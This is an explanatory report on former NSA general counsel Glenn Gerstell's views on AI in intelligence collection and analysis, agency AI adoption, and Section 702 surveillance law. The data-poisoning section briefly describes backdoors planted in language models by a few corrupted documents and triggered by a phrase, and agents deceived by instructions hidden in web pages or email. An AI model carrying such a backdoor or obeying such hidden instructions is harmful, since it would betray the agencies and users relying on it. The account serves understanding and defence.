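# Glenn Gerstell on artificial intelligence and the future of intelligence work

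## Who is Glenn Gerstell, and what has he said about AI and intelligence?

Glenn S. Gerstell is an American lawyer who was general counsel of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks, from 2015 to 2020. He is now a non-resident senior adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. He writes and speaks about technology and national security, most often about surveillance law, cyberattacks, disinformation and China. His fullest known statement on artificial intelligence (AI) in intelligence work is a long New York Times essay, *I Work for N.S.A. We Cannot Afford to Lose the Digital Revolution*, published on 10 September 2019. Only a small part of the essay is about AI, and he seems to have returned to the subject only in passing since.

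### From telecommunications law to the NSA

Gerstell graduated from Columbia Law School in 1976 and spent almost 40 years at Milbank, an international law firm. He worked mainly for the global telecommunications industry and ran the firm's offices in Washington, Singapore and Hong Kong, according to his CSIS profile, *Glenn S. Gerstell*. While practicing law, he also served on the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the president on systems such as power and water, and, according to the American Security Project, a research group, chaired Washington's water and sewer authority from 2001 to 2007.

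Gerstell told the legal magazine Lawdragon (2016) that he had always meant to practise law for a few years and then join the government, but had stayed at the firm Milbank for 39. He left as he approached the firm's mandatory retirement age of 65. He joined the NSA in August 2015, two years after former contractor Edward Snowden exposed the agency's mass surveillance programs. Columbia Law School's *A Transparent Top Secret Organization?*, a report of a talk Gerstell gave there, describes how Snowden's disclosures forced the agency's leaders to explain themselves to a skeptical public.

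The NSA's general counsel, its chief lawyer, advises the director on whether the Constitution, statutes and presidential orders permit a proposed operation, and on the internal rules that staff must then follow. While in office, Gerstell described on the podcast Intelligence Matters how the agency identifies surveillance targets and how it handles the names of people whose messages it picks up while watching someone else. The job also involves Congress. Gerstell later recalled that the NSA was heavily involved in supplying information to legislators when they last renewed a major surveillance law during his tenure, although the administration made the political decisions. ACC Docket, a magazine for company lawyers, compared his duties with those of its readers and found one large difference. Federal agencies have to work together, while most companies do not, and often cannot, coordinate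 their goals with other businesses.

Gerstell's background partly explains his concerns. The NSA gathers much of its information from networks that private companies own, under rules that Congress and the courts wrote for older technology. A telecommunications lawyer running the agency's legal office would see both problems every week. In his writing on technology, Gerstell constantly returns to how government and business relate and how slowly the law changes. He is neither an engineer nor an intelligence analyst, and does not claim to be. When he interviewed the NSA's director in 2023, he asked whether "my layman's perception" of China's growing skill in hacking was correct.

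### Intelligence work, and what "AI" means in it

The intelligence community is the group of US government agencies that gather and interpret information about foreign threats. It includes the NSA, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the Defense Intelligence Agency and parts of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). Josh Richman wrote in a June 2026 post on the technology site Techdirt that there are 18 such agencies. Gerstell put their combined annual spending in 2019 at roughly $60 billion.

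The NSA specializes in signals intelligence, which is drawn from foreign communications and other electronic signals. In *Confronting the Cybersecurity Challenge*, a keynote at a Duke University conference, Gerstell (2017) said that this was "only half of our work". The other half is cybersecurity, though the public tends to think signals intelligence is all the agency does.

Intelligence officers distinguish collection from analysis. Collection is obtaining raw information. For example, an agency might target a foreign official's email account and require the American company that runs it to hand over the messages. Analysis is working out what the information means for policymakers. Someone translates the messages, checks them against other sources, judges how reliable they are and writes a report, which may end up in the intelligence summary known as the President's Daily Brief.

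Section 702, a law that Congress passed in 2008 and that lapsed in June 2026, let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the compelled help of American companies and without a separate warrant for each target. In *FISA Section 702 Isn't Broken* (2026), Gerstell writes that there were almost 350,000 foreign targets in 2025. Only about 10,500 of them concerned the FBI; the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center handled the rest. Emily Harding, who directs the intelligence and technology program at CSIS, cites a government figure in CSIS's *Section 702* (2026) that information collected under the law supported 60 percent of the articles in the President's Daily Brief. No staff could read everything that hundreds of thousands of targets write and say, which is the basic reason agencies want machines to help.

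The kind of help AI offers has changed since Gerstell wrote his essay. In 2019, "AI" in an intelligence agency mainly meant machine learning that sorts and recognizes things. Engineers give a program many labeled examples, such as photographs of faces with names attached. The program adjusts its internal settings until its answers match the labels, and can then label material it has never seen. Such a system can pick a known voice out of thousands of calls or flag a truck in hours of drone video, but an analyst then has to work out why the truck matters. Gerstell's own examples are of this type. He mentions facial recognition and a driverless car that an adversary has tricked into ignoring a stop sign.

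By 2026 the term "AI" usually refers to language models and agents. A language model learns to produce text by training on vast quantities of it, and can translate, summarize, answer questions about documents and draft reports. An agent is a language model connected to tools such as databases and search engines, so that it can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. These systems sort material for analysts and also do some of the analysts' own work.

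The agencies' plans reflect this. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that within a couple of years "AI co-workers" would be built into all of the agency's analytic platforms to help with basic tasks. These include drafting, according to Lindrea (2026) in *CIA To Integrate AI 'Co-Workers' To Process Intelligence, Catch Spies*. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, gave a speech on his plans to speed up adoption, which the Washington Examiner reported in *John Ratcliffe fast-tracks adoption of AI within CIA* (2026). The NSA's cybersecurity chief expects AI to do "much faster" what now takes analysts days or weeks, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. The NSA is also reportedly reorganizing around AI. Its former director Paul Nakasone told Otto (2026), in *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*,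 that the overhaul was probably necessary but that its success would depend on execution.

These are mostly statements of intent, and they do not show how well the systems work on secret material. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes early signs of potential and current limitations, and recommends that research and development begin.

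### The 2019 essay

Gerstell opens the 2019 essay in the National Security Operations Center, a room at NSA headquarters where officers had kept continuous watch for 46 years. The senior officer there may alert the president at any hour. Another center downstairs tracks missile and satellite launches. If North Korea fired a missile at Los Angeles, Gerstell writes, staff there might detect it half an hour or more before it arrived, which in theory would give the military enough time to shoot it down.

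He then describes two attacks against which this arrangement is useless. The watchers can detect a cyberattack on a power grid only after it has happened, and a hypersonic cruise missile only seconds or at best minutes before it strikes. The country built its warning system for threats that leave time to respond, and Gerstell fears that new technology will leave national security agencies without that time more generally.

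He calls the cause "the digital revolution", by which he means the whole spread of connected devices, data, AI, quantum computing and related technologies. He draws four implications from it:

1. Technology will change faster than the country can adapt. Gerstell compares the car, which took from the late 19th century to the late 1960s to acquire serious mandatory safety features, with Facebook, which had raised hard questions of regulation within a dozen years.
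2. Cyberconflict will be constant and will reach into ordinary commercial and daily life. Some 40 states had offensive cyber capabilities in 2019, and he expects the tools to spread to every state and to common criminals.
3. Private companies will hold so much data that the balance of power between business and government will shift. He includes here the economic and technological challenge from China, which he thinks will force the two sides to work together.
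4. Online deception will weaken trust in government and other institutions, which will make the other three problems harder to deal with.

He concludes from these that the national security agencies must quickly accept that they need to change a great deal, and that the country must rework the relationship between government and the private sector, with the agencies taking part.

AI falls mostly under the first implication, and Gerstell names it in only four paragraphs of the essay. In one, he says agencies will have to rely heavily on AI to make sense of their data, and that setting norms for it will be harder than applying the Fourth Amendment (the constitutional bar on unreasonable searches) to electronic surveillance. In another, he discusses adversaries who corrupt AI systems. The other two mention AI in one sentence each, one as something foreign rivals will use and the other as a tool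 that may help the agencies cope. A fifth paragraph, on autonomous weapons, concerns AI without naming it. Quantum computing gets five consecutive paragraphs. This is not an essay about AI, although people interested in AI have read it as one.

The essay is also more tentative than its title. Gerstell calls it "more of a sketch than a finished painting" and leaves the solutions to policymakers and future agency heads. He lists several of the boldest ideas, such as a national service obligation to bring technical experts into government, as options for discussion and says explicitly that he is not advocating them.

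Sue Gordon, who had just left her post as the intelligence community's second-ranking official, also argued that month that spy agencies must fully embrace AI and build public trust to do so, according to Nextgov's *Spy Agencies Must Work Through AI’s Ethical Issues, Former Leader Says* (2019). Gerstell added an attempt to consider the combined effect of several technologies on the agencies, which he thought had received far less attention than the technologies themselves.

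Lawfare, a website on national security law, published a response to the essay that took up Gerstell's doubts about whether Western democracies could afford the necessary investment. The essay also circulated within the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created in 2018 to advise on AI and defense. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, later obtained the commission's emails under the Freedom of Information Act. They show that Katharina McFarland, a commissioner, shared the essay on 11 September 2019, the day after publication. The commission's chair, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, replied about two minutes later. He was impressed by the depth of argument and wrote that "a lot of this applies to us". His reply also went to other commissioners, including Safra Catz of Oracle and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft.

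Schmidt could not have read an essay of this length in two minutes, so he had either read it already or was responding to the summary in McFarland's message. That summary consisted of the essay's closing paragraphs, which do not mention AI. The exchange is good evidence that the essay circulated at the top of the commission and that its chair approved of it, but it is no evidence that Gerstell influenced the commission's later recommendations.

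### Writings and talks since 2020

Gerstell has published and spoken steadily since he left the NSA, and very little of this output concerns AI directly. CSIS lists seven events, podcasts, commentaries and pieces of testimony under his name between April 2020 and May 2025, and shows eight press items from 2024 and 2025. None of the fifteen has AI in its title. The list is incomplete, and a title does not reveal everything a speaker said, but the pattern is fairly clear. (CSIS has also published work on AI by other people, which is no guide to Gerstell's opinions.)

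His first pieces as a private citizen dealt with privacy. In April 2020, early in the pandemic, he wrote a commentary on public health surveillance. That August, in the CSIS podcast *Balancing Electronic Intelligence with Democratic Rights of Privacy*, he and the think tank's president, John Hamre, discussed how agencies can collect intelligence while respecting Americans' constitutional rights. In 2021 he turned to security threats, taking part in an event on the SolarWinds hack, a Russian intrusion into widely used software, and testifying to Congress on technology and information warfare. In March 2022 he warned in a second New York Times article that the United States was unprepared for coming cyberattacks.

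His podcast appearances have a similar focus. The Watchers introduces him as a leading voice on Russian disinformation, Chinese cyber threats and defense supply chains, and The Burn Bag Podcast's *The Tech Threat Matrix* covers disinformation, cybersecurity and geopolitics. The speakers' bureau Leading Authorities does mention AI in advertising one of his talks, in a list with the internet of things, 5G and cloud computing. The listing is promotional, but like the 2019 essay, it treats AI as one technology among several.

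The years from 2023 matter most here, because language models had become widely available by then and a former NSA lawyer might have been expected to comment on them. One direct mention of AI is in CSIS's *A Front Row View of the NSA* (2023), the transcript of Gerstell interviewing Nakasone, then the agency's director, on 10 August 2023. Gerstell asked how the country should think about China in advanced technologies, and gave "artificial intelligence, quantum, et cetera" as examples. Nakasone talked about the cyberattacks of 2021, encryption that could withstand a quantum computer, and partnerships with companies. Gerstell then asked whether people were exaggerating the Chinese threat, and neither man pursued AI at that point.

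Most of his recent work has been on Section 702. He hosted an event on it in May 2023. In *Why a Warrant Requirement for 702 Searches Will Do More Harm*, Gerstell (2024) opposed making the FBI get a court order before searching data the government already holds. His press appearances in 2024 and early 2025 were largely about TikTok and Chinese hacking. In April 2026 he urged Congress to renew Section 702 unchanged. By then the House minority leader had appointed him to the FISA Reform Commission, which Congress created to review how well its 2024 changes to the law were working.

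Congress did not take his advice in time. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), and the White House was still trying to restore it when the Freedom of the Press Foundation wrote *Trump officials urge renewal of warrantless spying law*.

Gerstell's latest known article, from April 2026, does not mention AI. Soon afterward, a coalition of groups opposed to the law raised the subject in a letter to the House, which the Consumer Federation of America published. They argued that AI can assemble innocuous-looking pieces of data into a detailed portrait of a person's private life, and that Congress should not renew Section 702 without reforms that account for this. Gerstell wrote in 2019 that AI could make an "ocean of data" intelligible to the agencies. In the work found so far, he has not said how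 this might affect Section 702, the surveillance law he has defended for the past three years.

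## How does he expect AI to change collection and analysis, and what must agencies do?

### The data-flood argument

Gerstell's case for AI begins with quantity. In the 2019 essay, Gerstell expects internet-connected devices and 5G phone networks to produce data in amounts he calls "incomprehensible", far more than agencies can interpret by their existing methods. He then argues as follows:

1. Agencies will need new systems to capture, store and analyze the data, which will take enormous investment.
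2. Money will not be enough. He thinks it "futile" to try to spend our way to success, so agencies must also find new ways to collect, manage and interpret data.
3. Any new approach will have to rely heavily on machine learning and AI.
4. Without the investment, agencies risk becoming much less effective, or "marginalized".

He supports only some of these claims. He gives no figures for the growth of data but does give examples. Large antivirus companies, with sensors on their clients' networks, already knew more about the state of the world's networks than any government agency did. Private satellite firms had ended the government's monopoly on detailed imagery. He also gives reasons to expect the investment to come late. No single event was forcing governments to spend, and he inferred from history that they would notice the shortfall only after a crisis.

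He offers much less support for the claim that AI is the answer. He describes no system that has worked, and does not consider whether agencies might do better by collecting less. He assumes that some of the data from millions of household devices reveals a threat; otherwise the data would not be a problem for the NSA. His wording is fairly careful, though. He writes that AI "opens up the possibility" of making the data intelligible, and he ties the risk of marginalization to underinvestment in general and, later in the essay, to agencies' lack of access to company data, not specifically to a failure to adopt AI.

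Gerstell still held this general view in late 2025, when he reviewed Anthony Vinci's book *The Fourth Intelligence Revolution*. Vinci is a former chief technology officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery. In the review, *From OSS to AI*, Gerstell writes that discussions of the new threats "inevitably conclude" that spy agencies must dominate technological and geopolitical change as well as adapt to it. He mentions his 2019 article as an earlier version of this case. He also quotes Vinci's prediction that AI will automate intelligence until "machines spy on machines", but neither endorses nor disputes it.

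### What a filter can do for analysts

Suppose, in an example that is not Gerstell's, that an agency uses machine learning to filter 10 million records, of which 100 matter. The filter catches 99% of the records that matter and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It finds 99 of the 100 but also flags 99,999 that don't matter, so only about one flagged record in a thousand matters.

The filter still saves a lot of time. An analyst who spent a minute on each record would need about 80 years of full-time work to read all 10 million, and about 42 weeks to read the flagged ones. But the analyst would spend almost all of those 42 weeks on false alarms, and someone who has dismissed 900 records in a row may easily dismiss the important one. Nobody will probably read the important record that the filter missed.

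The result depends heavily on how much data the agency collects and how often the filter raises a false alarm:

| Records held | Records that matter | False-alarm rate | True hits | False alarms | Share of flagged records that matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 100 | 1% | 99 | 99,999 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 million | 100 | 1% | 99 | 999,999 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 million | 100 | 0.01% | 99 | about 1,000 | about 1 in 11 |

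The flood of data Gerstell describes therefore makes AI more necessary but also makes filtering harder. If an agency collects ten times as much data and the extra material contains nothing important, the filter's false-alarm rate has to fall tenfold just to keep the analysts' workload the same.

A language model could read the flagged records as a second filter. If it had the same error rates as the first filter and made its mistakes independently, it would leave 98 important records and about 1,000 false alarms. In practice, the second system will often misclassify the same records as the first. Error rates measured on familiar material may also not hold for new material. In GovCIO's *AI Helping to Refine Intelligence Analysis*, an NSA researcher warns that an algorithm behaves unpredictably when it meets data unlike its training examples. NSA researchers still consider sorting large numbers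 of documents one of AI's most promising uses.

Some signals are too faint for any filter to detect. Thomas Mulligan, a former CIA officer now at the research organization RAND, gives an example in *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026) from the point of view of a foreign security service hunting American spies. People in every city throw paper cups on the ground every day, and very occasionally the person is an intelligence officer leaving a message for an agent. Mulligan doubts that any surveillance system could tell the difference, but the service can investigate every cup that a known or suspected intelligence officer drops. The NSA benefits in a similar way from choosing its targets before it collects, because a larger share of the records its software then processes is useful.

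### Data poisoning

Gerstell warned in 2019 that agencies would have to defend their analytic systems against "data poisoning", in which an adversary feeds misinformation to an AI system "to corrupt or defeat" it. His example is a driverless car that ignores a stop sign.

This description covers two different attacks. In data poisoning, as engineers use the term, the adversary corrupts the data a system learns from. For example, someone might add photographs of stop signs labeled as speed-limit signs, causing the finished car to misread real signs. In the other attack, the adversary leaves the training data alone and gives the finished system a deceptive input, perhaps by putting stickers on a real stop sign so that the car's software no longer recognizes it. Gerstell does not say how his adversary fools the car, but the best-known demonstrations of this kind used stickers, so his example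 probably illustrates deceptive input rather than the poisoning he names.

To guard against poisoned training data, an agency has to know where the data came from and test the finished model for hidden faults. To guard against deceptive input, it has to check incoming material against other sources for as long as it uses the system. Intelligence agencies are unusually exposed to both threats because much of their data comes from the people they are spying on.

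Research in 2025 and 2026 has generally made the threat look more serious. Experiments suggest that a fairly small number of corrupted documents can plant a hidden behavior even in a large language model, which works normally until a particular phrase triggers the behavior. An attacker can also try to deceive an AI agent by hiding instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. Most of this work concerns commercial and research models, so it is hard to judge how vulnerable classified systems are.

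Mulligan describes how an adversary could deceive signals intelligence agencies by using AI to produce ten convincing fake phone calls for every real one of intelligence value. In the filtering example, that would add 1,000 fakes to the 100 important records. A filter would flag nearly all the fakes, and a better filter would not help, because the fakes have exactly the features it looks for. Mulligan's answer is a human source who knows which calls took place, even without knowing what the callers said. The scenario is hypothetical, but it seems closer to the NSA's daily work than a driverless car does.

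### Talent, money and the lost technology lead

Gerstell suggested that a shortage of technical experts may hold agencies back more than the technology does. Many of the intelligence community's specialists on Russian and Chinese forces joined under President Reagan in the 1980s, and others built technical skills after the September 11 attacks. By 2019 many were close to retirement or had left for private companies. He doubted the agencies could replace them, because younger engineers believed they could change the world at a technology company and no longer looked to public service for a mission.

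Figures from former NSA director Paul Nakasone support the worry about age. According to Otto, he said in October 2026 that half of the government's national security workforce was over 50, only 10% was under 30, and 13.5% could retire immediately. Gerstell did not foresee that the government would speed up the departures itself. Just Security's *Harnessing the Transformative Potential of AI in Intelligence Analysis* reports that buyouts and early retirements under the Trump administration reduced the number of experienced analysts, and treats this as a further reason to adopt AI. But experienced analysts are also the people best able to notice when AI is wrong.

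Gerstell wrote that the country might have to spend significantly more than the roughly $60 billion a year it was spending on the intelligence community. Six weeks later, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, confirmed the figure, reporting $60.2 billion in *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure for 2019 National Intelligence Program* (2019). But this covers only the national program. The Pentagon's separate budget for military intelligence brings the 2019 total to $81.7 billion, according to ODNI's *U.S. Intelligence Community Budget*.

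| Fiscal year | National program | Military program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, appropriated | $60.2 billion | $21.5 billion | $81.7 billion |
| 2025, appropriated | $73.3 billion | $27.8 billion | $101.1 billion |
| 2027, requested | $81.9 billion | $50.0 billion | $131.9 billion |

The total rose by about 24% between 2019 and 2025, about as much as US consumer prices, so the agencies had little or no extra spending power. The requests for 2027 would be an increase even after inflation (ODNI, *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program*, 2026; Department of War, *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*). Most of the growth since 2025 would go to the military program. The government keeps the details secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much of any of these budgets pays for AI.

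The remaining obstacle Gerstell identified was that the government had lost its lead in much complex technology. He thought the most powerful computing and most sophisticated algorithms were arguably now in university laboratories and companies such as Google and Amazon, although the government still led in some fields, including nuclear energy and cryptography.

The NSA's own statements support his view of AI. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, wants access to "all" models. The agency also has a key role in a new government program in which companies voluntarily submit their models for testing.

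Relying on companies has already caused trouble. Early in 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, refused to lift restrictions on using its tools for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated its products a "supply chain risk", and President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase them out, which Anthropic challenged in court. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, without naming the company, said the agency could not let "the whims of a single company" limit its use of AI. The agency planned to buy from several suppliers. Gerstell had expected power to shift towards private companies mainly because they would hold the data, but this dispute was over who sets the terms for using the models.

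### What he wants agencies to do

Gerstell thinks much of the remedy is obvious: agencies should develop the technology and recruit and keep the people. He thinks the hard part is doing it, and he doubts whether the country has the money and political will.

His more distinctive proposal is that agencies should concentrate on work in which the government has a recognized advantage or must act alone, and leave more of the rest to private companies. He argues that this would avoid creating very large agencies, which might be inefficient and conduct intrusive surveillance. It would also make the agencies more dependent on companies, as the CIA has found.

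Gerstell lists several options without advocating them, including a national service obligation and some other arrangement for making private expertise available to the government. Both respond to his complaint that companies lure away people the government has trained. He does not say who would have to serve, for how long or at what pay. A short term might suit someone building software, but a person serving briefly could hardly replace an analyst with 30 years' knowledge of the Russian army.

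In an April 2020 Washington Post article, Gerstell and Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, proposed four changes to American intelligence in response to the coronavirus pandemic. They expanded on these in a webinar at George Mason University. Gerstell said there that the agencies understood political and military threats very well but lacked the experts in epidemiology and technology to study pandemics (Downing and McClain, 2020, *Webinar*). He wanted them to move into "fields that impact national wellbeing", though neither he nor Morell could promise the funding. Morell added that the government had built the intelligence community to find secrets, not publicly available information.

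That April, Gerstell also said that some staff might be able to work from home if agencies relied more on open sources, Defense One (2020) reported. Employees cannot take secret material home, which presumably puts off some of the engineers he hoped to recruit. None of these remarks concerns AI directly, but agencies can most easily use commercial AI tools on public information because it is not classified.

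### How agencies use AI in 2025 and 2026

Gerstell's forecast that agencies would rely heavily on AI now looks largely right, at least as a description of what they are trying to do. The clearest example is the Human Language Technology program at the NSA, his old agency. It automatically identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages, according to a 2026 article in The Cipher Brief, a national security website. This lets analysts sort through millions of intercepted communications and concentrate on the relevant ones, which is very close to the use he had in mind. But without published error rates, outsiders can't tell whether analysts find something useful in one flagged call out of ten or one out of a thousand.

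Kosiba wants AI to improve what analysts can do, not replace them. He said in GovCIO's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China* that the NSA has used AI for decades, but that the new models can do far more. He told an event covered by ExecutiveGov that people will always have to "double-, triple-check" the models' output to make sure the agency is complying with the law. This is a sensible safeguard, but it limits how much time the agency can save.

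The NSA is also replacing its directorates with five "mission centers", for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence, according to Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*. Matishak relied on anonymous sources, and the NSA did not comment. The agency's head, General Joshua Rudd, gave staff 30 days from early September 2026 to make the changes, and a former official expected the centers to be fully working by January 2027. The main aim is to get intelligence to military users faster.

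Gerstell had urged agencies to accept significant change quickly, and this restructuring is quick. But current and former officials are still angry about the agency's last restructuring on this scale, about a decade ago, which they think only added bureaucratic confusion. The agency abandoned a later plan.

The CIA's plans go beyond the 2019 essay, which treats AI as a means of making sense of data. The agency's AI "co-workers" will also help to draft key judgments, edit text and check drafts against professional standards, though Ellis said they "won't do the thinking" for analysts. He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. He said that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as written with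 no human involvement, a stronger claim than Defense One attributes to Ellis. It is hard to tell from a count of projects and a single report whether the CIA's analysis has improved.

Others want to redesign the whole process. Intelligence agencies have traditionally collected information, processed it, analyzed it and passed it on, in that order. In *Emergent Intelligence*, two CIA strategists and a retired CIA officer argue that there is now too much data for this sequence, and propose teams of people and AI systems that would do all four steps at once. Their proposal resembles Gerstell's call for entirely new methods.

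### Where AI helps less

Imagery, signals and open-source work suit AI because they involve plenty of data and measurable results. The Cipher Brief article argues that progress elsewhere is much slower, and that the main constraint on intelligence is now "tradecraft, not technology". Tradecraft here means the methods of running secret sources and of testing and presenting a judgment. An analyst may get a connection from AI in seconds, then wait hours or days while other agencies comment, someone validates the sources and a manager approves the report. Faster collection can lengthen the wait by adding more material to review.

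In his 2019 essay, Gerstell wrote little about how agencies should review AI-assisted work or how confident they should be in it, which is a real gap. He saw that money and software would not be enough, but he thought the difficulty lay mostly in making sense of the data. CIA analysts are only now experimenting with ways to validate and cite AI-assisted work.

There is less agreement about human spying. Gerstell's 2025 review recommends *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), a report from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a research group on technology and national security. The report describes AI as both an "existential challenge" to traditional human intelligence and a chance to revolutionize it. Mulligan agrees that AI will change how officers find, assess and persuade their sources, and expects AI surveillance to make their work abroad more dangerous. But he thinks human sources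 will become more valuable, because AI will make good technical collection affordable for many countries.

He compares this with betting on horses. In the 1980s, gamblers who used data and statistics beat those who relied on experience and made enormous profits. Every serious gambler now has the data, so the remaining advantage increasingly comes from instinct and judgment. If Mulligan is right, agencies must adopt AI to keep up, as Gerstell argued, but their advantage over equally well-equipped rivals will come mainly from information that AI cannot reach, such as what a foreign leader intends to do.

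## What law and oversight does he think AI-driven intelligence needs?

Gerstell has not proposed a law for AI in intelligence work, but he has taken positions on surveillance and privacy more generally. He wants the country to set privacy rules for new technology deliberately instead of leaving them to the courts case by case, and he thinks agencies need some access to data companies hold. He accepts audits, internal approvals and independent oversight, but opposes making the FBI get a warrant before it searches data it already has for information about Americans.

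### The Fourth Amendment and the third-party doctrine

The Fourth Amendment bars the government from unreasonable searches and seizures. To get a warrant, investigators must show a judge "probable cause", which usually means good reason to think the search will turn up evidence of a crime. Courts at first applied the amendment only to physical intrusion, and in 1928 the Supreme Court held that tapping a telephone line was not a search. It reversed that position in 1967 in *Katz v. United States*, a case in which FBI agents had attached a listening device to a phone booth. Since then the amendment has protected people wherever they can reasonably expect privacy.

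The third-party doctrine limits that protection. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), police asked a phone company to record the numbers a robbery suspect dialed. The Court held that he could not expect privacy in numbers he had voluntarily given to the company. The same reasoning could cover much of what people now give to email providers, shops and apps. The Court narrowed the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which generally requires a warrant for a week or more of someone's past phone-location records.

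Gerstell went through this history in the NSA's *Failing to Keep Pace* (2018), a speech he gave a month before the *Carpenter* decision. He complained that judges rule on whatever device is in front of them, so privacy law is backward-looking and hard to predict. He also pointed out that the Fourth Amendment does not restrict companies. The law may keep information from the government and still let a company sell it.

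His possible remedies included privacy and security reviews of connected products before they go on sale, much as regulators review new drugs, and stronger rules on notice and consent. He also suggested protecting communications according to what they are about rather than how they were collected. He thought industry standards might be enough without regulation, and said that neither he nor the NSA was asking for weaker privacy protection or more surveillance power.

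### Why he expects norms for AI to be harder

In the 2019 essay, Gerstell writes that norms for AI will be "even more fraught with difficulty" than those for electronic surveillance. The stakes are higher, he argues, because AI will be part of decisions about almost every aspect of people's personal, professional and commercial lives. He gives facial recognition as an example of how little time society now has. It became accurate enough to be useful within a few years, and its remaining errors led to a confused mix of lawsuits and statutes.

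This argument is about AI in society generally, and it doesn't show that rules for intelligence agencies in particular will be harder to write. A better argument, which Gerstell does not make, is that surveillance law mostly regulates identifiable acts, such as intercepting a call, whereas an AI system can draw new conclusions about someone from data an agency already holds, with no new interception for a judge to approve. He came close to this point in the 2018 NSA speech, where he said that enough pieces of personal information may together give a deeper picture of someone than any single piece.

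### "Some access" to company data

In his 2019 essay, Gerstell argues that companies will hold many times more data about individuals than governments could ever obtain, and that agencies will need "some access to that data" to keep the country safe. American ideas of privacy grew up around limits on government, and he asks what they still mean when Amazon, Google and others know so much. He rejects China's approach of holding the data centrally, but concludes that the United States must "recalibrate the balance" between government and business on data privacy.

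He adds that he is not advocating any particular approach, "much less suggesting greater surveillance powers". But he also writes in the essay that companies should have a greater responsibility to collect, analyze and keep "all this new data", and to make it available to the government with safeguards. He does not specify which data he means, but the sentence follows a discussion of network breaches, so he may have meant mainly technical data about attacks. If he also meant personal data, agencies would learn much more about people even without new legal powers. He also does not say what an agency would have to show to get the data, or who would decide.

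Agencies can also buy data. In April 2026, Gerstell wrote that purchases of Americans' information from commercial data brokers have nothing to do with Section 702, and that Congress should consider them "separately and thoroughly". Former intelligence and law enforcement chiefs also resisted combining the two issues in a letter reported by Nextgov's *Former national security officials urge Congress to renew Section 702 before expiration* (2026). Separating them is reasonable for drafting purposes, but Gerstell did not say what rule he would want for the purchases, which are the most direct current test of how much access "some" means.

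### Susan Landau's reply

Landau (2019), a computer scientist at Tufts University, wrote the most detailed response to the essay, *The NSA General Counsel's Proposal for a Moonshot*. She agrees with Gerstell that private companies cannot defend themselves against a determined state, that the government lacks people with both technical and intelligence expertise, and that Fourth Amendment law needs rethinking, but she thinks he is "wrong about the solution".

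Landau mainly objects to a larger NSA role in civilian cybersecurity. Since 1965 a civilian agency, now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has developed computer security standards for the non-military side of government. Congress reaffirmed that arrangement in 1987 over the NSA's objections. Companies around the world use the institute's standards, and Landau argues that they trust the institute largely because it is not a spy agency. She expects that, after the Snowden disclosures, NSA "help" will hurt American technology sales abroad.

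Landau contrasts Gerstell's view of privacy with that of Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who wrote in a 2012 case that the Court might need to reconsider the third-party doctrine because it is "ill suited to the digital age". Sotomayor saw the amount of personal information companies hold as a reason for stronger protection against the government. Landau thinks Gerstell's call for collaboration points toward weaker protection.

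Her reading goes further than his text. She says his argument "hints at" the government stepping in to protect personal data held by companies, and treats this as a proposal that the intelligence community should run civilian cybersecurity. Gerstell actually wrote that companies should carry more of the burden, with the agencies' "active support". He asked whether Americans would accept Britain's more integrated model but did not answer. Her contrast between Gerstell and Sotomayor is fairer, but he had quoted the same passage from Sotomayor's opinion in his 2018 speech, as a sign that the Court could see the limits of its own doctrine. He agreed with Sotomayor that the old rule fits badly, and although he did not adopt her suggestion of stronger protection, he never argued for weaker protection.

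### How Section 702 and US-person queries work

Gerstell has been much more definite about Section 702. Just Security's *A Response to the Brennan Center’s “Myths and Facts”* describes the first stages of the process, and Gerstell's articles describe the later ones:

1. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence file a certification with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which oversees national security surveillance. The court approves the program and its procedures for a year, not each target.
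2. The government sends companies such as Verizon and AT&T directives to hand over communications to or from listed email addresses and phone numbers, which the foreign targets use.
3. The NSA receives the communications. The FBI gets only those of targets connected to its full national security investigations.
4. If a target has written to an American, the agencies get that message too. Officials call this incidental collection.
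5. An FBI agent may later search the bureau's database for an American's name, phone number or email address. This is a US-person query, and it does not require a warrant.

### His case against a warrant

In February 2024, Gerstell argued that a query is not surveillance, because the government is only looking at something it has lawfully obtained. He added that every court that had expressly ruled on the question had found that no warrant was needed.

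He also thinks the loss of privacy is small. The FBI's database contains an American's message only if the American was in contact with a foreign target, and most queries find nothing. When a query does find something, the agent at first sees only how often and in what way the person appears. The agent must take further steps to read the content, and even then sees individual messages to or from the target, not the American's whole inbox.

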